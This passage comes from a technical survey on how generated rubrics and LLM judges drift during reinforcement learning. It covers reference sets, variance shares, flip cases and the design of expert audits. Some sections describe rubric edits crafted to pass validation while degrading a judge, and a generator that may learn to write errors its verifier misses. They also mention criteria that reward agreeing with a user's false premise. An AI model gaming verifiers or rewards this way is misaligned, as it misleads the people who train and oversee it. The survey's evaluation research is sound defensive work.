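They then gave other models criteria written by GPT-4o and Llama, and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scorers agree perfectly and near 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For dialogue, agreement was 0.73 to 0.81 with Llama's criteria and 0.40 to 0.78 with GPT-4o's. For biomedical summaries, it stayed below 0.2 for every criterion, including general ones such as relevance and clarity. The models' agreement on biomedical summaries was also low with human criteria, at 0.10 to 0.31 without examples, so the model-written criteria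 are not the only cause. These are older models, and current ones may agree more.

More agreement would not show that the criteria are right, because averaging over judges does not remove a bias they all share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes this argument about models trained on overlapping data with similar objectives. In its tests on Indian languages, combining judges moved the result towards the models' shared view.

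*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same problem when judges applied rubrics. Judges of different kinds and from different vendors agreed with each other more than with human labels, and their errors were correlated. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judge, even with more reasoning effort. The paper lists shared training, literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data cannot separate them.

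In the SQL case, any judge that treats the request as feasible will favour the misleading response, so ten such judges would all agree. Disagreement between models is still a useful reason to send a criterion to an expert, but a criterion can need expert review even when the models agree.

### A gap at one moment

Each of these comparisons measures a generator at only one point in time. A precision of 30% could come from a generator that has always been at that level or from one that started at 60% and drifted. Detecting drift would require repeating the comparison at several points in training.

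Even then, precision against the seed criteria would be a bad measure for added criteria. EvoRubric, for example, prompts its generator not to repeat the seed criteria, so a generator that followed this instruction perfectly would score zero. A better design would withhold some of the expert's criteria and count how many the additions recover.

A low score would still not prove drift, because experts may accept criteria they did not write. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators with business school grading experience wrote their own rubrics before seeing the automatic ones, and later rated every automatic rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable. Acceptance alone, however, is weak evidence that a model's criteria refine the experts' own. In RubricBench, a low score may also reflect dropped criteria. Its reviewer removed those that lacked consensus,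 so a model's criterion could count as a hallucination even if one annotator had written the same thing.

Comparing the scores that rubrics produce avoids having to match their criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues measured how closely the rankings from generated rubrics agreed with those from expert rubrics on the same responses, on a scale where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation. Their selected drafts averaged 0.364 over four benchmarks. Adding criteria from other drafts and from the prompt's explicit requirements left this almost unchanged, at 0.362. Adding criteria based on defects that a reviewing model found in deliberately bad responses raised it to 0.388. Searching for omissions and then pruning raised it to 0.408, and a second round raised it to 0.428. Some additions therefore bring a rubric's rankings closer to the experts', but the final agreement is modest.

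Skalnes and colleagues tested generated criteria more directly by having GPT-5.6-Terra edit its answers to 105 health questions until they met every generated criterion, then scoring the edited answers on the physicians' criteria. Scores on the physicians' criteria did not improve when the generated criteria came from the small model Qwen3.8-27B, and improved slightly when they came from Opus-5. Edits that made answers fail the generated criteria lowered these scores substantially. This drop is partly unsurprising, since an answer that fails a whole list of criteria has probably lost much of its content. Together, these results mean that generated criteria can help detect when answers get worse and still be poor targets for training.

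## Scoring the same responses under old and new criteria

Two very different lists of criteria can rank responses in the same order, and adding a single criterion can reverse a ranking. A team can see what an added criterion does by keeping the responses fixed and changing only the rubric. The team collects responses, has experts label them, scores them with the seed criteria, and scores them again whenever the rubric changes. This fixed, labelled collection is called a reference set (some papers call it an anchor set).

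Since the responses never change, any change in their scores comes from the rubric or the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) applies this reasoning to the judge alone, monitoring it by re-scoring items with frozen human labels while a system is in use. If the system gets worse, only its new outputs score lower, whereas if the judge changes, the scores of the frozen items change too.

When both the judge and the rubric have changed, the current judge has to score the same answers with the old rubric too. Suppose an answer scored 0.8 on the seed criteria in March and 0.6 on the extended rubric in June. If the June judge still gives it 0.8 on the seed criteria, the added criteria lowered the score. If the June judge also gives it 0.6 on the seed criteria, the change in the judge lowered the score and the added criteria made no difference to it.

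### A proposed measure

Shan and Shao propose a formula for the test:

$$\text{Drift}(c_k, t) = 1 - \text{corr}\big(s_t(c_k, x, y),\; s_0(c_k, x, y)\big)$$

Here $c_k$ is one criterion, $t$ is the training iteration, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response to it from the reference set. The score for that criterion is $s_t$ at iteration $t$ and $s_0$ at the start. The correlation is calculated over the whole reference set. Shan and Shao suggest Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. A drift of 0 means the responses rank in the same order as at the start, 1 means the two orders are unrelated, and 2 means the order is completely reversed.

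They suggest a human audit or a new rubric when the measure crosses a threshold. They also state that the measure's "empirical validation remains open", so nobody has yet shown that a high value predicts disagreement with experts.

The formula is for one criterion whose wording stays the same. It also works when adapted to total scores, as in the example below.

For a yes-or-no criterion, the drift value depends heavily on how many responses meet it. Suppose the judge changes two verdicts out of 100, one in each direction. If 50 answers met the criterion at the start, drift is 0.04. If only four did, it is 0.26. This supports Shan and Shao's advice against a universal threshold. If all 100 answers met the criterion, the correlation is undefined, and so is drift. A reference set for insulin storage therefore needs some answers that recommend the freezer, even if a good policy almost never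 writes one.

A uniform rise or fall in scores also doesn't affect correlation. It doesn't affect group relative training either, but it would change how many responses meet a fixed pass mark. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced judges with newer versions, re-scored a fixed pool of machine-learning research proposals, and found several kinds of change. The new Qwen judge was mainly more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma judge gave weak proposals lower scores and strong ones higher scores, so no single correction could restore the old scores. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each.

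Scores can change between runs even when the criteria don't. When Zhang and Yang ran the same version twice, the rank correlation (Kendall's, which is stricter than Spearman's) was 0.68 to 0.82 for the judges that worked properly. A team that didn't know this could mistake a drop from 1 to 0.75 for a change in the rubric. Scoring the reference set twice with nothing changed gives a baseline for this noise. Checking after every update adds chances of a false alarm, but sequential tests can control that risk.

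*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, when the date changed, and at the end. The results refuted the hypothesis that the judges would silently drift, though 12 essays over a short period could reveal only fairly large changes.

### Equal distance from the seed

Suppose experts rank five responses from A, the best, to E, the worst. The seed criteria and two possible extensions give these scores:

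| Response | Experts' rank | Seed | Extension 1 | Extension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| E | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The seed ties A with B and C with D. Both extensions break the ties, in opposite directions. Each has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the seed, so drift by the formula is 0.05 for both. (The ordinary correlation of the scores is also the same for both, at 0.93.)

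The seed criteria have a rank correlation of 0.95 with the experts. Extension 1 raises this to 1.0, so it is a refinement, while extension 2 lowers it to 0.8, so it is drift.

Distance from the seed can't by itself separate refinement from drift, whatever formula is used. Swapping A with B and C with D turns extension 1 into extension 2 and leaves the seed scores unchanged. So any measure that compares only the seed's scores with an extension's, without taking into account which response is which, must give both extensions the same value. A limit on distance would therefore block both extensions or neither, and only a rubric that keeps the seed's ties has zero distance.

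Expert judgements can separate them, but labels collected at the start may not be enough. If experts only marked responses as good, fair or poor, they might have called both A and B good, and those labels would not show which extension broke the tie correctly. The experts may also have changed their minds since. And if the team has already used the stored labels to decide which additions to accept, high agreement with those labels partly results from that selection. New expert judgements on the pairs that the rubrics order differently avoid these problems.

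### Which criteria steer the score

If the ranking has changed, the next step is to find the criteria responsible. A criterion's weight is a poor guide to its effect on the ranking. For example, a saturated criterion, which every response meets, doesn't affect it however many points the criterion carries.

Let $s_k$ be the amount that criterion $k$ adds to a response's total score $S$, after weighting. The criterion's share of the score variance is

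$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\text{cov}(s_k, S)}{\text{var}(S)}$$

Because $S$ is the sum of all the $s_k$, the covariances add up to $\text{cov}(S, S)$, which is $\text{var}(S)$. The shares therefore sum to one.

As an example, four answers are scored with the extended insulin rubric. All four give the correct storage conditions, and none recommends freezing. The two long answers meet all four added criteria, and the two short ones meet none. One long answer and one short answer warn against sunlight. The totals are 41, 34, 17 and 10 points.

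| Criterion | Origin | Share of positive weight | Share of score variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct storage conditions | seed | 24% | 0% |
| Warning about sunlight and heat | seed | 17% | 8% |
| Durations by insulin type | added | 17% | 27% |
| Rolling cloudy insulin | added | 15% | 23% |
| Pens in use | added | 15% | 23% |
| Referral to package insert or professional | added | 12% | 19% |

The seed criteria hold 41% of the positive weight but account for only 8% of the variance. The referral accounts for more than twice as much variance as the sunlight warning, although it is worth 5 points and the warning 7. This is because an answer that meets the referral criterion also meets the other three additions, so the four act almost as a single 24-point criterion for length. If half the answers had met each of the last five criteria, independently of the others, the four additions would have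 accounted for 75% of the variance instead of 92%.

Examination boards have used this measure for years under the name "achieved weighting". *The Achieved Weightings of Assessment Objectives as a Source of Validity Evidence* (Stringer, 2014) calculates it for English school examinations by multiplying an exam paper's correlation with the total mark by the ratio of their standard deviations, which gives the same quantity as the share above. In one science qualification, a written paper meant to count for 40% achieved closer to 25%. Stringer also points out that coursework marks often bunch near the top, which makes coursework count for less than intended.

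The mismatch is common outside education too. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) used a related measure of importance to study six composite indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. The stated weights hardly ever matched the variables' real influence. Because the variables were correlated, often no set of non-negative weights could produce the intended influence.

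*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes checking what fraction of a rubric's total weight belongs to criteria that an expert panel endorses. This check is easier because it needs no responses, but it can mislead. If the panel endorsed only the seed criteria in the insulin example, the endorsed share would be 41% of the positive weight, even though those criteria barely affect the ranking.

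A criterion's share includes whatever it has in common with the other criteria. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), every pair of the five rubric criteria correlated at 0.45 or more over 210 attempts, with factual integrity and presentation the least correlated pair. Removing a criterion and totaling the scores again shows what it contributes by itself. If the judge assessed each criterion separately and the team kept the verdicts, the team can do this without running the judge again. Shares can also be negative. A criterion that rewards brevity would have a negative share among the four insulin answers, because the short ones score lower overall.

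A team should calculate the shares on both the reference set and the policy's current responses. The seed's share on the reference set falls only if the rubric or the judge changes, but its share on current responses also falls as the policy learns to meet the seed criteria, even if the rubric is good. Since training compares only responses to the same question, the team should calculate the shares on current responses within each question's group.

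A large share for the added criteria can be appropriate, since the experts may now care about them. But several trivial criteria can outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of two answers about the capital of France. When all criteria have equal weight, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

Changing the weights may not be enough to fix this. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes weights that correct for correlation, so that near-duplicate criteria don't count several times. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested that weighting with the criteria and the judge's verdicts held fixed, and found no consistent improvement. Removing or rewriting a criterion that pushes the score in the wrong direction is probably a better first step.

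### Flip cases

A flip case is a pair of responses whose ranking reverses when the new criteria are added. In the earlier insulin example, an answer without the correct storage conditions overtook one that had them. With a flip case, a physician can judge which of two responses is better instead of answering an abstract question about the rubric.

Looking at flips also saves expert time. Suppose $N$ pairs have a clear order under both rubrics. Let $b$ be the number of flips towards the order the experts prefer and $c$ the number of flips away from it. Agreement with the experts then changes by exactly $(b - c)/N$, because every other pair counts the same before and after. For example, 100 questions with four responses each give 600 pairs. If 60 flip, experts need to judge only those 60 to measure the change. If they prefer the new order in 45 and the old one in 15, agreement has risen by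 30/600, or five percentage points. When there are too many flips for the experts to judge, they have to judge a sample instead.

Broken ties also need recording. In the example with responses A to E, neither extension reverses any order set by the seed, so counting only reversals gives zero flip cases. Refinement and drift differ here only in how the extensions break the two ties.

Comparing only agreement rates can hide many changed verdicts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two language models on a test of common-sense reasoning. On 241 questions, one model was right and the other wrong. Each model was right on about half of these (121 and 120), so their total scores were almost identical. In the same way, two rubrics could agree with experts nearly equally often while giving opposite verdicts on hundreds of pairs.

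Some verdicts flip even when nothing has changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for that pair. Two single runs would disagree even more often, since either one can go against the majority. The flips were concentrated in certain pairs, with about three in ten never flipping and 28% having a flip rate above 20%. On average, 11 runs were needed for their majority verdict to match the verdict from all 50 with 95% probability.

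These figures are probably high for most uses. The study had only 29 pairs, chosen because both responses were good, and the judges were older models that picked a winner directly instead of scoring criteria. Even so, a team should compare the number of flips between two runs of the old rubric with the number between the old rubric and the new one. In Zhang and Yang's results, switching to a new version of the judge changed a similar share of the top-ranked proposals for Qwen (37%) and Gemma (39%). However, this exceeded the turnover between repeat runs by only 12 points for Qwen, compared with 35 for Gemma.

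### Why the reference set needs several domains

A reference set drawn from one kind of question can miss a change that affects another kind. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied edited rubrics that had passed validation on a benchmark of response pairs in which people had marked the better response. They measured the judge's agreement with people on a second set, the target domain. In their illustrative overview diagram, agreement stays at 0.85 on the benchmark but falls from 0.85 to 0.63 on the target domain.

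With one edited rubric, agreement on the benchmark rose slightly, from 0.686 to 0.706, while agreement on the target fell from 0.826 to 0.547. This loss of 27.9 percentage points was the largest measured. The benchmark and the target both consisted of human preferences about which response was less harmful, so a topic label such as "safety" would not have separated them. For helpfulness, the largest loss was 9.5 points.

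Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for harmful edits, so these losses show what validation can miss, not what usually happens. When rubrics were written without feedback on the judge's performance, the same judge lost only 2.1 to 4.7 points on the target, even though the team again selected the most harmful candidates.

Other common checks did not catch the worst case either. In all 30 blind comparisons of the texts, an independent model chose the edited rubric over the seed. A majority vote of three judges raised agreement on the target only to 0.569. A second safety benchmark did not help, because agreement rose there too, from 0.869 to 0.892. For one set of helpfulness questions, however, adding a second benchmark cut the loss from 9.5 points to 4.3.

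In one flip case, two responses answered the question "Do you cheat when playing games?" One said no and explained that cheating is unfair to other players, while the other gave a one-sentence denial. People preferred the explanation, as did the judge with the seed rubric. With the edited rubric, the judge chose the bare denial because it engaged less with the question. In another case, a user with a computer problem asked for a short answer, and the edited rubric favoured the shorter of two replies. Ding and colleagues treat this as drift, but that is less clear because the user asked for brevity, and an expert might side with the edited rubric.

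A single average over a mixed reference set would hide such losses. Suppose 90% of the set comes from one domain and 10% from another, and agreement in the smaller domain falls from 0.85 to 0.63. Overall agreement falls by only 2.2 points, and a gain of about 2.5 points in the larger domain would cancel that drop. The reference set should therefore be stratified by domain, with enough responses from each to report agreement separately. Agreement should also be reported by domain when the judge changes. Zhang and Yang's Mistral judge gave nearly all research proposals the same score but could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

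Each stratum has to be large enough to detect a fall in agreement. With 100 pairs per domain, a fall from 0.85 to 0.63 would be clear, but a fall of five points would not. A five-point fall could come from only five changed verdicts, all moving away from the experts, and chance alone would send all five in the same direction one time in 16. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had this problem when a judge re-assessed 500 citations from identical prompts. In part of the sample, verdicts changed for 23.8% of citations in one experimental condition and 11.3% in another, but the paper draws no conclusion from the gap because it is based on 63 citations.

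The mix of responses within a stratum also affects the measured shift. On proposals Zhang and Yang had chosen partly because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, the new Gemma judge looked stricter by 0.30 standard deviations. On a broader pool, the difference was 0.11 and may have been zero. Clearly good or bad responses are useful for checking that a judge can still tell them apart, but ordinary responses give a better estimate of how far its scores have moved.

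Reference sets also go out of date. Responses collected before DR Tulu's toy run would not have included literature surveys with Python code, so they would all have scored the same on a criterion against irrelevant code, making it look useless. A team can add batches of recent responses with new expert labels and keep the old batches so that earlier comparisons remain valid.

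## What repeated human audits have found

Re-scoring fixed responses shows how added criteria change the scores, but people still have to read the criteria to judge whether they are sound, and they have to do so more than once to detect drift. Unusually, Guan and colleagues had people read EvoRubric's added criteria repeatedly during training.

### The EvoRubric audit

Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics independently checked the added criteria for the same 20 randomly chosen medical prompts after each of four epochs (passes through the training questions). They judged every criterion then in each prompt's pool, and a majority vote decided whether it was valid. The audit covered the 8B and 14B models, plus an 8B run without the verifier, which normally removes invalid criteria.

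| Invalid criteria / all criteria in the pools | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2/185 (1.1%) | 4/199 (2.0%) | 8/177 (4.5%) | 8/157 (5.1%) |
| 14B | 2/167 (1.2%) | 3/191 (1.6%) | 7/170 (4.1%) | 6/139 (4.3%) |
| 8B without the verifier | 18/149 (12.1%) | 32/132 (24.2%) | 52/157 (33.1%) | 75/192 (39.1%) |

The annotators sorted invalid criteria into six kinds. The counts below are for the final pools.

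| Kind of invalid criterion | 8B | 14B | 8B without the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with medical fact, or rewards agreeing with a user's false premise | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| Repeats a base criterion in other words | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Demands a format that has no bearing on clinical accuracy | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Rewards length for its own sake | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Asks for something nobody could check or do, such as testing an ointment's pH at home | 0 | 0 | 5 |
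| Gives generic advice that fits almost any medical question | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The verifier kept invalid criteria rare, and training without it lowered benchmark scores, but the verifier may not have slowed the growth of invalid criteria. In the 8B pools, they rose from one for every 92 valid criteria to one for every 19 with the verifier, and from one for every 7 to one for every 1.6 without it. Both increases are roughly fivefold, although the first starts from only two invalid criteria. The run without the verifier also removed the verifier's part in the rubric generator's reward, so the gap between the runs reflects both screening and training.

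The verifier's judgments matched the annotators' 78.5% of the time at 8B and 81.2% at 14B. A verifier that accepted everything might have matched them about as often, because in the run without a verifier, 88% of the criteria in the pools were valid after the first epoch and 61% after the last. With the verifier, about 95% of the criteria that reached the final pools were valid, so many of the disagreements were probably over criteria that it rejected and people would have kept. Such mistakes narrow the rubric without raising the share of invalid criteria.

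### Repetition grew more than error

The annotators also counted the distinct valid dimensions in each pool, which are valid criteria missing from the base list, counting those with the same meaning once. Their share of all criteria in the pools fell from 89.2% to 75.2% at 8B and from 91.6% to 76.3% at 14B.

Invalid criteria account for only 4 of the 14 points lost at 8B, and repetition accounts for the rest. Valid criteria that added no new dimension rose from 18 of 185 (10%) to 31 of 157 (20%). EvoRubric checks new criteria against the pool only for exact text matches, and the verifier checks for overlap in meaning only with the base criteria, so a reworded copy of a criterion already in the pool can get in.

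Repetition can cause drift even if every criterion is valid. If three differently worded criteria in the insulin pool all check for storage times by insulin type, that point counts three times.

### Testing the trend

The rise from 1.1% to 5.1% rests on 22 invalid entries across the four epochs. The Cochran–Armitage test, a standard test for a trend in proportions, checks whether so many of them would fall in the later epochs by chance:

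$$z = \frac{\sum_i t_i\,(r_i - n_i\bar p)}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left[\sum_i n_i t_i^2 - \left(\sum_i n_i t_i\right)^2/N\right]}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the epoch number, $r_i$ the number of invalid entries, $n_i$ the number of entries, valid or not, $N$ the total number of entries over the four epochs (718), and $\bar p$ the overall invalid share (22/718, or 3.1%).

The epoch numbers of the 22 invalid entries add up to 2×1 + 4×2 + 8×3 + 8×4 = 66. If the invalid share were the same in every epoch, the expected sum would be 53.4, with a standard deviation of 5.05. This gives $z$ = (66 − 53.4)/5.05 ≈ 2.5, and a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 1 time in 80. The same test gives $z$ = 2.1 for the 14B model and 5.7 for the run without the verifier.

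These values assume that all the entries are independent, but errors in criteria for the same prompt tend to occur together. If a patient's question contains a false premise, for example, the generator might write several criteria that reward accepting it. Each 8B pool averaged about nine criteria, so a correlation of just 0.08 between those in the same pool would increase the variance by a factor of about 1.6. That is enough to bring $z$ below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance.

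Criteria also persist from one epoch to the next, and the test counts them again each time. If every invalid criterion stayed once it arrived, the 22 entries would be only eight different criteria. An error that arrives in the third epoch and stays counts twice towards the rise. (One that is there from start to finish adds almost nothing to it.)

A bootstrap over prompts deals with both problems:

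1. For each of the 20 prompts, keep the counts from all four epochs together.
2. Draw 20 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Add up the counts and calculate the change in the invalid share.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval for the change.

Each prompt is included or excluded with all its criteria, so criteria that go wrong together stay together, as do repeated appearances of the same criterion.

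The result depends on how the errors are spread across prompts. Suppose all pools are the same size within an epoch, and the two invalid criteria in the first epoch belong to two different prompts. If the eight in the last epoch belong to eight other prompts, the invalid share fails to rise in only about 1% of the bootstrap samples. If they belong to two other prompts, with four each, 12% of the samples include neither prompt and so show no rise. Both cases have the same invalid shares in the first and last epochs, but only the first would be convincing evidence of a rise.

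Guan and colleagues published only totals over the 20 prompts, and the bootstrap needs the counts for each prompt. Until those are available, the rise at 8B is suggestive. The rise without the verifier is much firmer, since it would stay significant even if the variance were eight times what the test assumes. The invalid share rose in all three settings, which is somewhat reassuring, but the settings share the same 20 prompts and annotators. Even a bootstrap over prompts would not show how much the result varies between training runs.

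### Worse criteria or old ones that stay

The annotators' figures describe everything in the pools, including criteria left from earlier epochs, so the invalid share can rise even if the generator isn't writing worse criteria. If two invalid criteria entered in each epoch and none left, the pools would contain 2, 4, 6 and 8 of them, which is close to the 2, 4, 8 and 8 in the 8B pools.

Invalid criteria might well outlast valid ones, because saturated criteria leave the pool and the policy may learn to satisfy a sensible criterion sooner than one that conflicts with medical fact. The generator could also be getting worse. Its reward depends on the approval of a verifier that never changes, so it may learn to write errors that the verifier misses.

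Recording when each criterion entered the pool would help separate these explanations. If the share of new criteria that are invalid stays flat, old errors are accumulating, and the remedy is to re-check the pool periodically. If that share rises, the verifier needs replacing or updating. The policy trains on the errors in either case.

### What "valid" meant

The audit used the same six kinds of error that the verifier's prompt lists. It therefore shows how well the verifier caught the errors it was designed to catch, and it could miss other kinds. Guan and colleagues do not report how often the three annotators agreed. They describe a separate comparison of final responses as blind but do not say this of the audit, so the annotators may have known which epoch or run a criterion came from.

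The audit did not measure how close the criteria were to experts' original criteria. The base criteria in these runs came from a model, and the audit left out the variant with experts' criteria. A criterion could pass by being factually sound, checkable and new, even if the experts would never have included it. The annotators judged whether criteria were valid, not how much they should count, so a sound criterion with far too much weight would also pass.

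An invalid criterion, such as one that rewards saying that insulin can be frozen, should not count at all. A valid but unimportant criterion is reasonable, but experts wouldn't want it to affect the score much. The advice on rolling cloudy insulin may be an example. Only the category for generic advice comes close to measuring importance, and the annotators found no generic criteria in the final pools of the two runs with the verifier. A pool could therefore be 95% valid and still make the rubric differ greatly from what the experts care about.

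Tkachenko and colleagues give an example from a question about a possible severe allergic reaction. Their system added four criteria. One required the response to avoid stating with certainty whether the condition was anaphylaxis and to avoid guaranteeing an outcome. A doctor would probably call that criterion valid. But when the system later pruned its list, it removed criteria that rewarded hedging over clarity and scored something the physicians' rubric did not. The pruned rubric ranked the responses in the same order as the physicians'.

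In *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, the generated rubrics included 137 criteria that the software's maintainers had not written. The paper classes 76 of these (55%) as routine or defensive checks that reviewers often leave implicit, so the maintainers may not have thought them worth writing down. When experts saw the generated rubrics after finishing their own, they often agreed with additions they had missed.

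### One-time audits by experts

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for decisions about hospital patients, reports the most detailed audit by physicians. A model wrote the criteria for each case with access to what later happened to the patient. Four physicians could then mark each criterion as suitable or unsuitable, edit it, add others, and rank the list by importance. They reviewed 230 cases and made 2,496 judgements of individual criteria.

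The physicians marked 89.1% of the criteria as relevant, but the two specialties differed. Two orthopaedic surgeons rejected 16.9%, while two family doctors rejected 6.0% and edited none. The surgeons wanted exhaustive answers, and one called missing something "medical negligence". The family doctors preferred the answer first and thought exhaustive tests wasteful. The two pairs judged different cases, which may explain some of the 11-point gap, but the gap is larger than the 4-point rise in EvoRubric's 8B pools. A team that changed auditors halfway through training could easily mistake a difference between people for drift, so it is a strength that Guan and colleagues used the same annotators and prompts throughout.

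Unlike a valid-or-invalid vote, ranking the criteria shows which ones experts consider most important. Both pairs of physicians mostly accepted the model's criteria but reordered them extensively, and in 49 of 50 sampled cases they put accuracy and completeness first. The audit took place only once and didn't start from criteria written by experts, so it can't show whether the criteria were drifting.

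Other one-time audits report high approval, but their measures are often too coarse to detect drift. For *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated generated rubrics for 60 tasks done by AI agents. Average scores out of 5 were 4.3 for relevance, 4.2 for lack of overlap and 4.1 for completeness, all within 0.4 of those for expert-designed rubrics. The generated rubrics sometimes missed unusual but important cases, such as how an agent should handle a test meant to block bots.

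In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, annotators rated the automatic rubric as either strongly aligned with their own or "divergent but still valid" in 96% of judgements. Detecting drift requires counting these two answers separately, because ratings could shift steadily from the first to the second while the total stayed at 96%.

Small human checks can also reveal problems with a model's verdicts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model judged 98.0% of 51,583 criteria valid. Two of the paper's authors checked 100 of them and agreed with the model on 92%. The model would have rejected about two criteria in a typical sample of 100, so even if the authors disagreed with both rejections, they would still have rejected about six criteria that it accepted. The true invalid share may therefore be closer to 6% than 2%.

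### Systems that nobody audited this way

An audit of OnlineRubrics would be the most informative, because the system adds criteria to lists that people wrote. To help choose a judge, Rezaei and colleagues collected human judgements on responses to 500 prompts from each of their two datasets. Those judgements covered only the original criteria, and only a model examined the added ones.

In one example, a question about making a ring-shaped molecule from glyoxal, the paper shows criteria that both variants of the system added. Five of the six attributed to the second variant concern how a protein called NRF1 protects neurons, which has nothing to do with the question. This may be a mistake in preparing the figure. If it isn't, the system was rewarding a chemistry answer for discussing neurons, and anyone reading the list would have noticed.

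*SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) uses expert answers as a safeguard instead of an audit. The system keeps a criterion when a model judges that the expert's answer meets it and the policy's answers do not. On medical questions, some of the criteria with the highest possible reward were "Uses plain text formatting without LaTeX" and a limit of three paragraphs. EvoRubric's annotators would probably have rejected these as irrelevant demands about format. The criteria scored well because the expert answers happened to be formatted that way, so tying criteria to expert answers can bring in the experts' formatting habits along with their medical judgement.

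Two other papers involve people in their evaluations but don't have them audit the criteria. *CARE* (2026) also changes its rubrics during training, but the 200 items people checked were reference answers, of which they approved 199. *SkillCoach* (2026) comes closer, comparing how well initial and evolved rubrics for the same 50 tasks cover key points that people had prepared. But a model determined which points each rubric covered, and the paper says that this is not a new human annotation study. Coverage also can't fall when a rubric gains irrelevant criteria, so it would miss drift caused by adding them.

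## Designing an audit when expert time is limited

Few teams can have experts read every added criterion. Ten additions for each of 5,000 questions would make 50,000 to read, and many would be gone by the next pass through the data. A team has to judge the whole rubric from a few hundred expert ratings, so it should decide in advance what the experts will rate, how to choose those items and how many it needs.

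### What the experts should judge

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, recommends separately validating a generated rubric, the judge's use of it and the whole grading workflow. Experts can check the rubric by reviewing individual criteria, the judge's use of it by reviewing verdicts, and the workflow by comparing pairs of responses.

Reading a criterion takes little time and shows whether its text is sound, but not how the judge applies it. To check a verdict, the expert reads a response and decides whether it meets the criterion. To compare a pair of responses, the expert picks the better one without seeing the rubric. Flip cases test the rubric's effect most directly, but they take longest to read and don't show which criterion is at fault.

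Experts should probably spend most of their time reviewing the criteria, which are the quickest to judge and the easiest to fix. The team can then check verdicts for the few criteria that account for the most score variance, and reserve some hours for flip cases.

Auditors should split compound criteria before drawing a sample. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, merging several criteria into one raised a rubric's average relevance score, because each merged criterion addressed more of the task. An expert may also overlook one unsound requirement in a criterion when the other four are sound.

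### Correct, important and correctly weighted

For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of finance and legal questions, an independent expert marked each criterion in the final rubrics "agree" or "disagree", and agreement was 93.9%. A single answer like this is quick to collect, but it doesn't show whether an expert who disagreed found the criterion false, unclear or trivial.

Asking experts several questions about each criterion can reveal differences that a single overall judgment would hide. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts answered four yes-or-no questions about 272 criteria: whether each was medically valid, stated a single requirement, would materially improve an answer, and added something the others lacked. Half the criteria came from single models, and the other half were supported by three models. Both experts judged at least 98.5% of each half valid. But they judged that 99.3%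 of the three-model criteria would materially improve an answer, compared with about 86% of the single-model ones. The share of criteria that passed all four questions differed between the halves by only 3 percentage points for one expert and 6 for the other, and both confidence intervals included zero.

Even the "relevant" test was lenient. It accepted useful optional detail, so the advice on rolling cloudy insulin would probably pass. An audit for drift therefore needs to establish whether each criterion is correct, whether it matters for the question being answered, and how much it should count.

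For the last one, experts can see all the criteria for a question in random order, without their weights, and rank them by importance. The team then compares this ranking with the rubric's weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide* made a similar comparison for expert-written rubrics and found that in 10 of the 48 it could score, criteria with higher weights tended to get lower ratings from a panel of five personas played by GPT-5.5. The panel may be wrong in some of these cases, but the seed weights are still worth checking too.

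### Mixing seed and added criteria

Auditors who know that a model wrote a criterion may judge it more harshly or trust it more. The audit sheet should therefore mix seed and added criteria, hide their origin and use the same format for both. The two ConRub-Med experts saw only the medical question and an anonymous list of criteria, and neither saw the other's answers.

The seed criteria also provide a baseline for the rejection rate. If auditors reject 5% of the added criteria and 4% of the seed criteria, the additions are about as sound as the seed criteria. If they reject 5% of the added criteria and none of the seed criteria, the additions are worse, provided the samples are large enough for the difference to be reliable.

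Experts will recognise criteria they wrote themselves, so the panel needs some members who did not write the original criteria. The original experts should still take part, since the audit is about their views. At the end, panel members can guess which criteria a model wrote. If half the criteria are model-written and the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

Planting a few control items in the audit shows whether auditors are paying attention. *The Hitchhikers Guide* uses four kinds: criteria that an expert should accept, plausible criteria from a neighbouring subject, generic statements about quality, and unrelated criteria. For the insulin question, these might concern, respectively, refrigeration, vaccine storage, being "clear and helpful", and the capital of France.

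### Detecting changes in the auditors

Exam boards have long known that some markers are stricter than others. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes, estimates that strictness along with the quality of the work and the difficulty of the task. A simplified version for a yes-or-no audit is

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_i - \lambda_j$$

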